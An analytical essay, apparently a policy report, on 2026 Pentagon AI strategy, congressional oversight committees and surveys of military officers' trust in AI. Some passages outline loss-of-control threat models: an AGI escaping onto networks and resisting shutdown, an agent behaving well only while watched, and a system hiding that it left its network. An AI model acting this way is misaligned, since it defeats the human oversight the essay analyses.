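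What leaders say about AI risk can change with the audience. In May 2026 Vice President JD Vance warned graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Four months later he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The two positions are compatible, because officers can exercise their own judgement whether or not the government regulates AI companies. But either speech alone would give a misleading idea of how much AI worries Vance.

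Some officers have urged caution about battlefield AI, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Officers have little to gain from disagreeing with their secretary in public, so their dissent is more informative than agreement would be. It shows that not all military leaders share the official view, but not how many others privately agree with the dissenters.

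### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. He directed the armed forces to become "AI-first" and described military AI as a race. One of the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects", GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

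Most of the specific orders are about speed. The CDAO must get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must make this a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. The CDAO also ranks AI projects by speed and impact, and reports on them monthly to the deputy secretary. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in law. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. These orders are better evidence of the leadership's priorities than the talk of dominance that accompanies them.

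In the Department of War memo, the risk from model behaviour is that a company might build a model that refuses a legitimate order. Under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", Hegseth barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He also wanted models without supplier rules that might limit lawful military uses, and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. The unclassified text does not contain the word "safety" or any instructions for what to do if an AI agent stops following orders. The memo has a classified annex, which might cover the subject.

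Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has a more ordinary reason for hurrying. He believes the department has historically used too little AI, as Annett and Giordano (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. An official who agrees with him would see the January orders as making up for lost time, and might think the department had already been cautious for long enough.

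### What does "imperfect alignment" mean?

In its most quoted sentence, the strategy tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system behaves as intended. If he meant that, the US defence secretary has considered the danger of misaligned AI and decided to accept it. But managers also use it to mean agreement between offices, and if he was using it in that sense, he was telling officials not to wait for everyone to sign off.

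The surrounding text mostly supports the managers' meaning. The sentence comes in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", after an instruction to measure adoption rates and before an order to set up metrics for how quickly projects deploy. Nothing in the paragraph is about how models behave. Hegseth used forms of "align" twice more in the memo, both times about policy, once for consistency with the president's AI plan and once for bringing existing policy guidance into line with his orders.

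But "alignment" could also refer to how AI behaves, since the strategy is about AI and the word is among the best-known terms in the field. "Risks" is also a slightly odd word for a failure to get every office to agree, and contractors and engineers who read the sentence would probably think of AI behaviour first. The text doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, so the sentence isn't proof that Hegseth has weighed the danger of misaligned AI.

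Legal analysts at the Institute for Law & AI took the line as a sign that the Pentagon would put speed ahead of security, without trying to settle its meaning (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). They contrasted it with a law that requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Their reading fits either meaning. The offices that take longest to agree often include the testers and the lawyers, so an order to proceed without full agreement may also mean proceeding with a less reliable system.

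Whichever meaning Hegseth intended, he also applied one judgement to very different systems. Fast deployment is much easier to defend for a chatbot that drafts supply forms, where a clerk can correct mistakes, than for an agent that helps choose targets. He did not indicate when slower deployment would be the better choice.

### Replies to the call for a slower pace

The argument became public in September 2026. A former researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at 10 per cent, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed the warning, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). He also said the department had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. His opinion of the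 warning is hard to separate from his department's dispute with Anthropic.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea. A slower pace would affect their own companies, which sell AI to the government, so their call is harder to dismiss as a rival's tactic. It could still serve their interests, for instance by holding back competitors who are catching up.

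Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, replied on 23 September, a few hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive in the United States. "While there are risks with any technology that you're integrating," he said, "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that he also said American companies were ahead and would stay ahead. He said up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 in the whole department who had used AI before it.

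Not everyone was asking for "unilateral disarmament", a powerful phrase to an audience that remembers the Cold War. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI development, had called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an agreement that would bind both countries. Stanley's objection does not apply to a pause that China also observes, unless he thinks China would cheat. Slower progress would not disarm anyone either, because the armed forces would keep the models they already have and could continue using them for the purposes he described, such as faster contracting and better logistics.

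Stanley put AI's dangers in the same class as those of "any technology", which suggests faults that engineers find and repair during installation. Many practitioners in the IST survey evidently had a different kind of danger in mind, since they thought loss of control was a real possibility within a decade. Stanley's public remark was short, though, and he may hold a more detailed view in private.

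Other officials expressed similar views. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that the United States must not lose the AI race, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. President Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", but he left some room for oversight when he suggested an "AI Force". He posted that the government would "watch over" AI as it grew and would also be "looking for BAD", as Graham (2026) reported in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*.

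### Rivalry with China and the shared risk of an accident

The case for speed rests first on the premise that the military that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one that invents it. Mitre told senators that the history of military innovation supports this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* also argues that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. If this is right, a military loses advantage every month that an office spends on approvals.

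A lead might also grow by itself. In March 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask whether AI could become so good at AI research that one side would gain an enduring lead. He also asked how well the United States could detect AI development in secret Chinese data centres (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). A country that can't detect cheating has reason to distrust a pause, and if leads are permanent, a single mistake would put it behind for good. If the United States paused and China secretly didn't, the United States would give up its position while Chinese developers carried on with the same dangerous work, perhaps under weaker safeguards, and the world would be little safer.

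The argument is weaker when the danger is an accident. An AI system that escapes control could damage networks in both the United States and China, whichever country built it. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American and Chinese developers each run a 5 per cent risk of such an accident, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then about 9.8 per cent. If the American developer stopped and the Chinese one continued as before, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. If both slowed down enough to halve their own risk, it would fall to about 4.9 per cent, and neither would have gained on the other.

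Those who favour speed are right that a one-sided halt would leave about half of this danger in place and have serious drawbacks. But winning the race would not remove the danger either, since the 5 per cent risk from the American side would remain however far behind China was. Their best answer is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and make its systems safe. That is a good reason to want a lead, provided that the country is willing to give up some of it. Stanley said that the United States was ahead, and he argued that it should keep pushing.

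In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, described two AI races, the first being the familiar competition with China for economic and military supremacy. He warned that AGI would either submit to law or become a law unto itself. According to Népszava, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation, and he accused the department of avoiding risk assessment that it is able to do well.

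Some precautions make sense even if China takes none. If an army's own AI agent wrecks its supply network, that army is weaker whether or not the Chinese army tests its agents. In a May 2026 letter, Banks (2026) asked the administration which AI policies the United States would want for its own security, even if it knew that China would cheat, and should also discuss with China. The following month he urged officials to plan for AI that can improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Banks is among the members of Congress most worried about China, and he also worries about the risks of AI itself.

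The practical disagreement is over how much time such precautions take. A critical article in The Nation (2026) predicts that haste will almost certainly produce flawed weapons and less accountability. The Council on Foreign Relations wants faster adoption, but calls the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy". That is true when a week-long test prevents a recall, but less true when nobody yet knows how to test for the failure, as with an agent that behaves well only while it is being watched. An official then has to choose between waiting and taking the risk.

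### What RAND told senators

Mitre gave a Senate Armed Services subcommittee a much broader list of dangers in March 2025. The fourth problem on his list, AI as an independent actor, is the one the Pentagon's public statements mention least. He described an AGI with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and act across computer networks without human control. In the extreme case, it would resist being switched off because a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals. Mitre called AGI plausible and said its consequences would be so large that the government should plan for it, though he didn't claim that any of these dangers was certain.

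Mitre's fifth problem is that states may act on what they *think* a rival's AI can do. He warned that a misreading could lead to a pre-emptive strike or an arms build-up. Official talk of a race could raise this risk, because Chinese planners have to interpret speeches about dominance, even when Hegseth means them to encourage his own staff.

Mitre suggested that senators use the five problems to judge how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. The January AI strategy is narrower, but judging it by the same five problems shows what it focuses on.

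| Problem in Mitre's testimony | Closest passage in the January 2026 strategy |
|---|---|
| A sudden "wonder weapon" | Simulation and experiments to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| A shift in the balance of power | The main theme, with orders on adoption, data and computing power |
| AI as a tutor for amateur weapon-makers | None |
| AI as an independent actor | None, unless "imperfect alignment" refers to AI behaviour |
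| Instability from the race itself | The phrase "AI arms race", with no mention of danger from it |

A memo about adopting AI does not need to cover amateur weapon-makers, who are partly other agencies' concern. Omitting the fourth problem is harder to excuse, because the memo also orders the development of AI agents for battle management.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing at which Mitre spoke, introduced a bill four months later to make the Pentagon set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The testimony may not have prompted the bill, which the U.S. Congress (2025) published in July. The proposal became law that December in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, with a less specific name for the committee. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the defence secretary to establish an "Artificial Intelligence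 Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026.

The committee's duties still include AGI. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or achieve AGI. It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it and how to defend against them. It must also consider how general-purpose AI would affect commanders, including whether humans could override it. The law calls for guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making, but only "to the extent practical", which gives the department considerable discretion.

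Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" but not AGI, so the committee will have to choose a definition. If it chooses a strict one, officials could conclude that the matter can wait.

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the services, the CDAO's chief, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The committee's great strength is that these people can move money and change orders. The law does not name the under secretary for policy, who normally helps approve autonomous weapons, or the director of operational test and evaluation, who checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, though the secretary may add them. The law also does not require any member from outside the department.

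The committee must meet at least once every three months and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027. The department has to publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material from before 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had established the committee or that it had met. They point out that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the lack of public material does not prove neglect. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues expect that its busy members will be tempted to hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. In March, Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the committee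 within 60 days.

The committee's quarterly timetable fits poorly with the January strategy, under which a new model could reach military users within 30 days of its release and be in use for two months before the committee next met. The deputy secretary receives monthly figures on how fast AI projects are moving and co-chairs the committee's quarterly discussion of where they might lead. He will probably pay more attention to the speed figures, because people tend to manage what they measure most often.

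In June 2026 an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon to study the security implications of AGI, competition with China and defences against enemy AI. The proposal suggests that interest in the subject extended beyond the Senate.

### A new name for the Pentagon's AI office

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office. The office changed its branding, but its programmes, contracts and partnerships continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

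The change followed an executive order of September 2026 in which Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and the rules on responsible use stay the same.

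The new name is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon has built superintelligence or expects to soon. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the government's usage more aspirational than accurate. Stanley said the office's mission was to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority, but under the new vocabulary that term could include tools as simple as a chatbot that summarises emails.

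The renaming could still do some harm, because it takes away the ordinary word for a separate danger. An officer who warns that nobody could control superintelligence may now sound as if she is complaining about GenAI.mil. If researchers ask officers how likely people are to lose control of "super intelligence" without defining it, some will answer about future machines and others about software they already use.

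### Britain and China

British defence documents put more emphasis on whether people can rely on a system. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy's five principles for military AI include human responsibility and reliability. A November 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned those principles into duties for the teams that build and run AI systems. The ministry also wants to adopt AI quickly, partly because Britain's rivals are doing so. But it presents trustworthy systems as a condition of moving fast, whereas Hegseth listed testing among the possible obstacles.

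The British government has also been clearer about alignment. Its 2021 *National AI Strategy* said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, and the term there clearly describes the AGI itself, not a lack of agreement between offices. The strategy was a civilian document, though, so it does not show that British generals shared the concern.

China's official position sounds cautious. In a position paper for a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, China asked states to keep military AI safe, reliable and controllable, and opposed using it to pursue hegemony. Chinese diplomats use "hegemony" mainly to criticise the United States, so the paper was partly an argument against an American lead. Like a speech by Hegseth, it is weak evidence of what officials privately believe.

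Chinese defence specialists' journal articles are more useful, because they are written for other specialists. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of these articles in Chinese. The specialists expected AI to be central to future wars, but they also described technical problems that could hold China back, and questioned whether AI systems could be trusted. Some may have pointed out weaknesses in the hope of getting money to fix them, but their articles are still evidence against the idea that the Chinese military is racing ahead without any doubts.

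Some Chinese officers have also worried about the speed of command. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study for the Center for a New American Security, described Chinese military thinkers who expected that human minds would eventually be unable to keep up with combat between machines. IST's respondents ranked a similar fear highest among military uses. This may be a particular problem for China, because the Communist Party insists on firm control of the armed forces, and commanders can't guarantee that control in a battle they are unable to follow.

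It is much less clear how widely Chinese leaders share such views. In a March 2026 letter, Banks asked the Pentagon to find out how Chinese policymakers understand the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and whether their beliefs resemble those of their American counterparts. His request suggests that he thought Washington did not already have a good answer.

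## What makes officers trust or distrust military AI?

The Pentagon can order its forces to become "AI-first", but an officer who distrusts a system can still leave it unused or overrule everything it recommends. Researchers in the United States, Australia and Finland have asked military personnel what would make them rely on AI, and the answers are fairly consistent. Officers put more trust in a system that is accurate, harms few civilians and can be stopped by a person, and less in one that chooses and attacks targets by itself. However, nearly all the systems they judged were hypothetical, and the researchers barely addressed AI that pursues goals nobody gave it.

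### An experiment at the war colleges

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Army War College and the Naval War College, whose students include many of the country's future generals and admirals. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the Army's college, ran a conjoint experiment at both in October 2023. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an early account, reports nearly 100 good responses and describes them as a convenience sample. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives the size of each effect.

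Most of the officers were between 36 and 55. Each read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. The description listed nine features of the technology, and a computer program picked the setting of each one at random. The officer rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust) and then went on to the next description, nine in all. Two of them might have looked like this:

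| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Air | Ground |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection |
| Precision | Maximum | Moderate |
| Autonomy | Full | Shared with a human |
| Civilians killed | 0–2 | 20–22 |
| Soldiers saved | 200–220 | 0–2 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | Medium |
| Regulation | None | International |
| Also used by | China | France |

If an officer gives System A a 2 and System B a 4, and the two differ in every respect, nobody can tell which feature made her trust A less. With more than 800 ratings, this problem largely disappears because the program picks the settings at random. On average, the fully autonomous systems are about as precise, as deadly and as well regulated as the ones that share control with a human, so the difference in average trust between the two groups estimates the effect of autonomy.

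Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral and 0.25 is one step of the original scale. His main estimates were these:

| Change in the described system | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
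| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space. Which other countries used it didn't matter either, even if they were China or Russia. The number of soldiers saved mattered less than the number of civilians killed. Average trust was 0.58 for systems that saved the fewest soldiers and 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians. Some officers weighed the two against each other. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

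The size of each effect in the table depends on how far apart the options are, and going from two deaths to hundreds or more is a far bigger change than going from "moderate" to "maximum" precision. The table therefore doesn't show that officers care about civilians three times as much as precision. An experiment that stopped at 20 deaths would probably have found a smaller effect for civilian deaths.

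The evidence for the effects at the bottom of the table is also weak. Lushenko counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time. He made more than 20 comparisons, so about two would pass that test even if no feature mattered. The effect of protection only just passes, but the effects of civilian deaths, precision and full autonomy would pass even with a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

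The officers trusted systems that shared control with a human most (0.68), ahead of fully autonomous systems (0.59) and manually operated ones, so more human control did not always bring more trust. Trust in fully autonomous systems fell further when they carried out strikes. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". That demand is as much about blame as about error, since the same officer might accept lower accuracy if a named person were in charge.

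Lushenko emphasizes international regulation, but his results don't show that officers preferred it to US regulation. Average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under US rules, too close to distinguish in a sample this small. It seems safer to say that officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones. Officers who wanted Congress to approve military AI also reported more trust, but the evidence is weak, and Lushenko could not randomly assign that opinion as he did the systems' features.

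He describes the officers as sceptical, though "lukewarm" would be fairer. Some were sceptical, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But nearly all the averages he reports are between 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of the neutral midpoint, and only the systems that killed the most civilians averaged below it.

A bigger problem is that Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence on "strategic-level decision-making", meaning leaders' deliberations over whether and how to fight, but the officers read about an army using a new technology in a war that had already begun. The scenario gave details such as the platform and the number of soldiers saved. An officer's low rating of an autonomous strike system is weak evidence of whether she would trust software that advises a president to mobilise. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over because senior officers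 have to connect battlefield tactics to strategy, and he cites a survey of British officers by Miron and colleagues that found similar concerns at every level of war. He also suggests testing this by rewriting the scenario around deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, his results are best treated as evidence about weapons and battlefield systems.

### Are younger personnel more trusting?

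In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. Lushenko reported that the cadets trusted the described systems more than the senior officers had, which fits the common assumption that younger soldiers, who grew up with computers, will accept AI more readily than their commanders. The cadets were also more willing to accept a system that misidentified more targets, especially if it contributed a great deal to the mission.

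The findings therefore supported the assumption about age, at least for the level of trust. Lushenko did not think misplaced optimism explained the gap, because the cadets recognised the errors and accepted them for the sake of military success. But someone who has never had to answer for a strike on the wrong building may find a false identification easier to forgive. Cadets and war college students differ in age, rank, education and experience, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these matters. Among the senior officers, rank made only a limited difference. Lushenko also cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of AI, which casts doubt on the idea that youth alone produces trust.

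Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow published an article in 2024 on American cadets' attitudes to future war, which they discussed with another philosopher, Adam Henschke, in a US Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Military writers often picture a "centaur" team, in which a human directs a machine. Sparrow and Henschke think that future forces may look more like a "minotaur", in which AI makes the decisions and humans carry them out. Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions, and that they might be "digital immigrants" as much as natives. If he is right, instructors can strongly influence cadets' trust, and age matters less than people assume. His remark leaves open what kind of training would work and whether the trust would be deserved.

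Sparrow was more worried about the second point. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better than their elders and see that the old fears were silly. Or the fears may have been right, and young people may have stopped noticing the harm because it is everywhere. A survey that finds cadets more trusting is equally consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the cadets' trust with how often the system was right.

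### How much control people want to keep

The Australian evidence is older and comes from a bigger sample. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) describes an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged between 18 and 24. The survey described robots with four levels of independence and asked whether the trainees would be willing to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission".

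When a human controlled all of the robot's functions, 3.3 per cent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it. This rose to 6 per cent when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions alone. Opinion changed sharply at the third level, where the robot could decide to use force within set areas according to preprogrammed rules, and 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it.

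At the fourth level the robot was a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Galliott and Wyatt wrote that a majority of the cadets would refuse to deploy with it, but their own figures point to slightly less than half. Among army cadets, 48.2 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, compared with 50 per cent in the air force and 41.9 per cent in the navy, which averages about 47 per cent when weighted by the size of each service in the sample. About 13 per cent of cadets said they were fully willing, only slightly fewer than at the third level.

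Some of the cadets' reluctance was probably a reaction to the word "robot". Twenty-seven of them did not want to deploy even with a machine under complete human control. Galliott and Wyatt point out that this description fits equipment the Australian forces already use, such as remotely operated gun turrets, which presumably few of these cadets would refuse to serve beside.

American soldiers gave a more practical account of what control means to them. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, surveyed more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, between December 2023 and September 2024. The researchers work at the Army centre that develops its guns and munitions, and wanted advice for engineers. They gave out four questionnaires, some in person after mock battles. In the main one, 88 people wrote about lethal autonomous weapons in their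 own words.

Their views on using such weapons ranged from never using them to fully accepting the machine's decisions, with various forms of human permission in between. They were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and identifies targets than with AI that fires. Those who would use a lethal system wanted to be able to intervene at every step of an attack, and above all wanted an emergency stop that could prevent friendly fire. Some also expected to stay close to the machine and watch it more carefully than an ordinary weapon, which would offset some of the labour it was supposed to save.

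Many of their doubts were about battery life, weather, network connections and weight rather than the machines' intelligence. They also worried that machines cannot adapt when something unexpected happens. A soldier may leave a robot behind simply because they think it will run out of power. A survey that measured only overall trust would score this soldier about the same as one who objects to machines killing people.

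The soldiers' demands for accuracy are harder to interpret. In free-text answers, they asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly troops and civilians. On a separate questionnaire, 22 soldiers said how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its output, and the averages were only 70 to 80 per cent. If a system reported 75 per cent confidence in each of 100 identifications, and its confidence figures were accurate, about 25 would be wrong. The two sets of answers can still be consistent, because the second questionnaire covered several phases of an attack, and it is sensible to investigate a possible target on weaker evidence than you would need to fire at it. But some soldiers may have considered 75 per cent confidence good without thinking about how many errors it implies. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution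 because there were so few respondents.

In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer course in 2023 and 2025 about AI in command. In total, 134 people answered, 69 per cent of those invited, and they had typically served for ten to fifteen years. They were asked to respond to a statement that advanced AI could independently manage "precisely defined and limited military operations", including giving orders to soldiers. Many objected that decisions about lives and lethal force must stay with a human, who can also answer for them in court. Others saw no harm in AI giving orders when only one order is possible. Some would let AI command autonomous systems but not people.

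Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers want a human "on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises the system and can step in. But in several of the comments they describe, officers wanted more than that. Those who wanted humans to have "the last word" were describing a human *in* the loop, whose approval the system needs before it acts. The difference matters when an attack takes seconds, because a supervisor may notice a mistake too late to stop it, while a system that waits for approval may be too slow to be useful.

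### Needing a system without trusting it

Between the two Finnish surveys, opinion changed most clearly on whether armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025, it had moved significantly against such limits. In most of the written answers, respondents now argued for using AI as widely as possible, because not every country would show restraint and Finland's restraint would only give its adversary an advantage. Some earlier respondents had defended the limits because they considered the technology immature and valued human thinking. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed whoever was on the course each year, so the shift may reflect differences between the two groups as well as changes of opinion.

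This is a change in what officers think Finland needs, and it does not show that they had come to trust AI more. When asked whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield, many said they would if someone had tested the system thoroughly and they understood how it worked. Others said they could not yet rely on it. An officer could want AI in every headquarters because Russia will have it and still want a person to check what it produces.

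Lushenko's war college experiment supports distinguishing officers' trust in military AI from their desire to have it. Turunen and Keinonen report that American officers, like Finnish ones, see adversaries' use of AI as a main reason to develop it. Yet telling officers in the experiment that China or Russia had adopted a system did not make them trust it more. Some trusted it less, and one suspected that China might already have found a way to defeat it. This makes sense, because a rival's adoption of a system gives officers a reason to want it without showing whether it works.

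In the podcast, Lushenko said that senior officers had learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because their leaders describe AI as decisive. If that is common, the number of systems a force has adopted will overstate how much its officers rely on them, and a commander who hears no objections to a new system should not assume that her subordinates trust it.

### Why the results don't add up to a league table

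All of these studies found resistance to machines that kill without a human decision, in three countries and among people aged from about 18 to over 50. Because the researchers used different methods and had different aims, this is reasonably strong evidence that a large share of people in uniform object to such machines.

Levels of trust are hard to compare across the surveys because each measured something different. Respondents averaged 0.65 on Lushenko's scale, 51.7 per cent of Australian cadets were willing to deploy with a partly autonomous robot, and Finnish officers gave answers such as "somewhat agree". The Australians also answered in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI familiar, and many of them probably took "robot" to mean an armed, tracked vehicle. Turunen and Keinonen say that their own survey is not directly comparable with the American and Australian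 ones because of differences in wording, respondents' education and culture.

The Finnish officers were told to assume that the use of AI was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which probably raised their support. In Lushenko's experiment with American officers, regulation raised trust by about 0.09. If Finnish officers are similar, the assumption removed one of their objections.

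Turunen and Keinonen also say that all the studies show officers trusting AI more as they understand how it works. Mezzacappa's soldiers did want a system to show how it had reached its conclusions. But Lushenko's experiment did not test this, because none of its nine features was about whether the system could explain itself. Such a feature would be well worth adding, because an explanation can raise trust whether or not it is correct.

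Only Lushenko's two surveys allow a direct comparison by age and rank. The Australian participants were nearly all the same age, the Finnish participants were all in mid-career, and Mezzacappa and colleagues could collect little demographic information about the soldiers they studied.

### Questions nobody asked

The Australian survey came closest to measuring concern about loss of control. Cadets considered a list of 13 risks, and 75.5 per cent rated "loss of human control" as important to their willingness to deploy, compared with 59.4 per cent for problems of accountability. Only safety and accuracy were rated important by clearly more cadets, at 83 and 86 per cent. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more cadets feared a system that might "go rogue" than worried about who would take the blame.

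That may be right for some cadets, but others could have ticked this box because they wanted to control the weapon themselves or imagined an enemy jamming the radio link. Cadets in 2019 had little reason to think of misalignment, and the phrase on the list would not have prompted them to.

The other surveys treat a bad system as an inaccurate one. In Lushenko's experiment, a system could misidentify targets or kill civilians, but it could not deceive its operators. Mezzacappa's soldiers wanted an emergency stop, which helps only if the system shuts down when it is used. Mitre warned senators about a system that would resist being switched off. Soldiers who have never heard of that possibility may feel safe because they have an emergency stop.

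The Finnish survey asked whether commanders should refrain from cyber operations whose consequences they do not precisely know. Many officers answered that the consequences of military operations are never known precisely, and that the usual risk assessment is enough. This is sensible when humans run the operation, because an officer can estimate the damage to a power grid or a hospital. It fits an AI agent less well, since the agent might choose a target the assessment did not cover. The survey question was not about agents, so the replies are not evidence of what officers think about them.

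Researchers could fill this gap cheaply by adding a tenth feature to Lushenko's experiment. Officers would be told either that the system had never left its assigned network during testing, or that it had left once and hidden the fact. Defence ministries would learn more from the results than from another question about robots. If officers marked the second system down no more than they marked down one with moderate precision, that would suggest they see misalignment as one more kind of error. If their trust collapsed, that would suggest they already see it as something worse.

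Officers' trust in AI under stress may differ from what they report in a survey. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Tired officers might rely too heavily on a system (automation bias), or they might ignore one they had rated highly, much as Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that troops under fire preferred crewed aircraft to drones. Lushenko also cites research showing that high initial trust in AI tends to decline as people see it make mistakes.

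An experiment at West Point came closer to measuring behaviour, because cadets identified a target, received advice and could then change their answer. The soldiers in the Army survey seemed to recognise the limits of their own opinions. They wanted to try the systems in bad conditions before relying on them, hear from other soldiers who had done so, and see test results from people with no stake in the outcome.

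## Does knowing more about AI lead to better judgement of it?

West Point cadets know more about AI than civilians of their age, and in an experiment with a simple, checkable task they were less likely to follow bad advice from an AI. The experiment repeated an earlier one on the public in nine countries. Neither experiment shows that knowledge caused the better judgement, because the researchers compared people who already differed and did not train anyone. There is much less evidence about the judgements senior officials have to make about AGI.

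### The experience curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people's background in AI increases. People with the least background tend to reject its advice (algorithm aversion). Those with a little background rely on it too much (automation bias), because they know enough to think they understand AI but not enough to recognise its limits. Those with the most background fall between the two and rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants.

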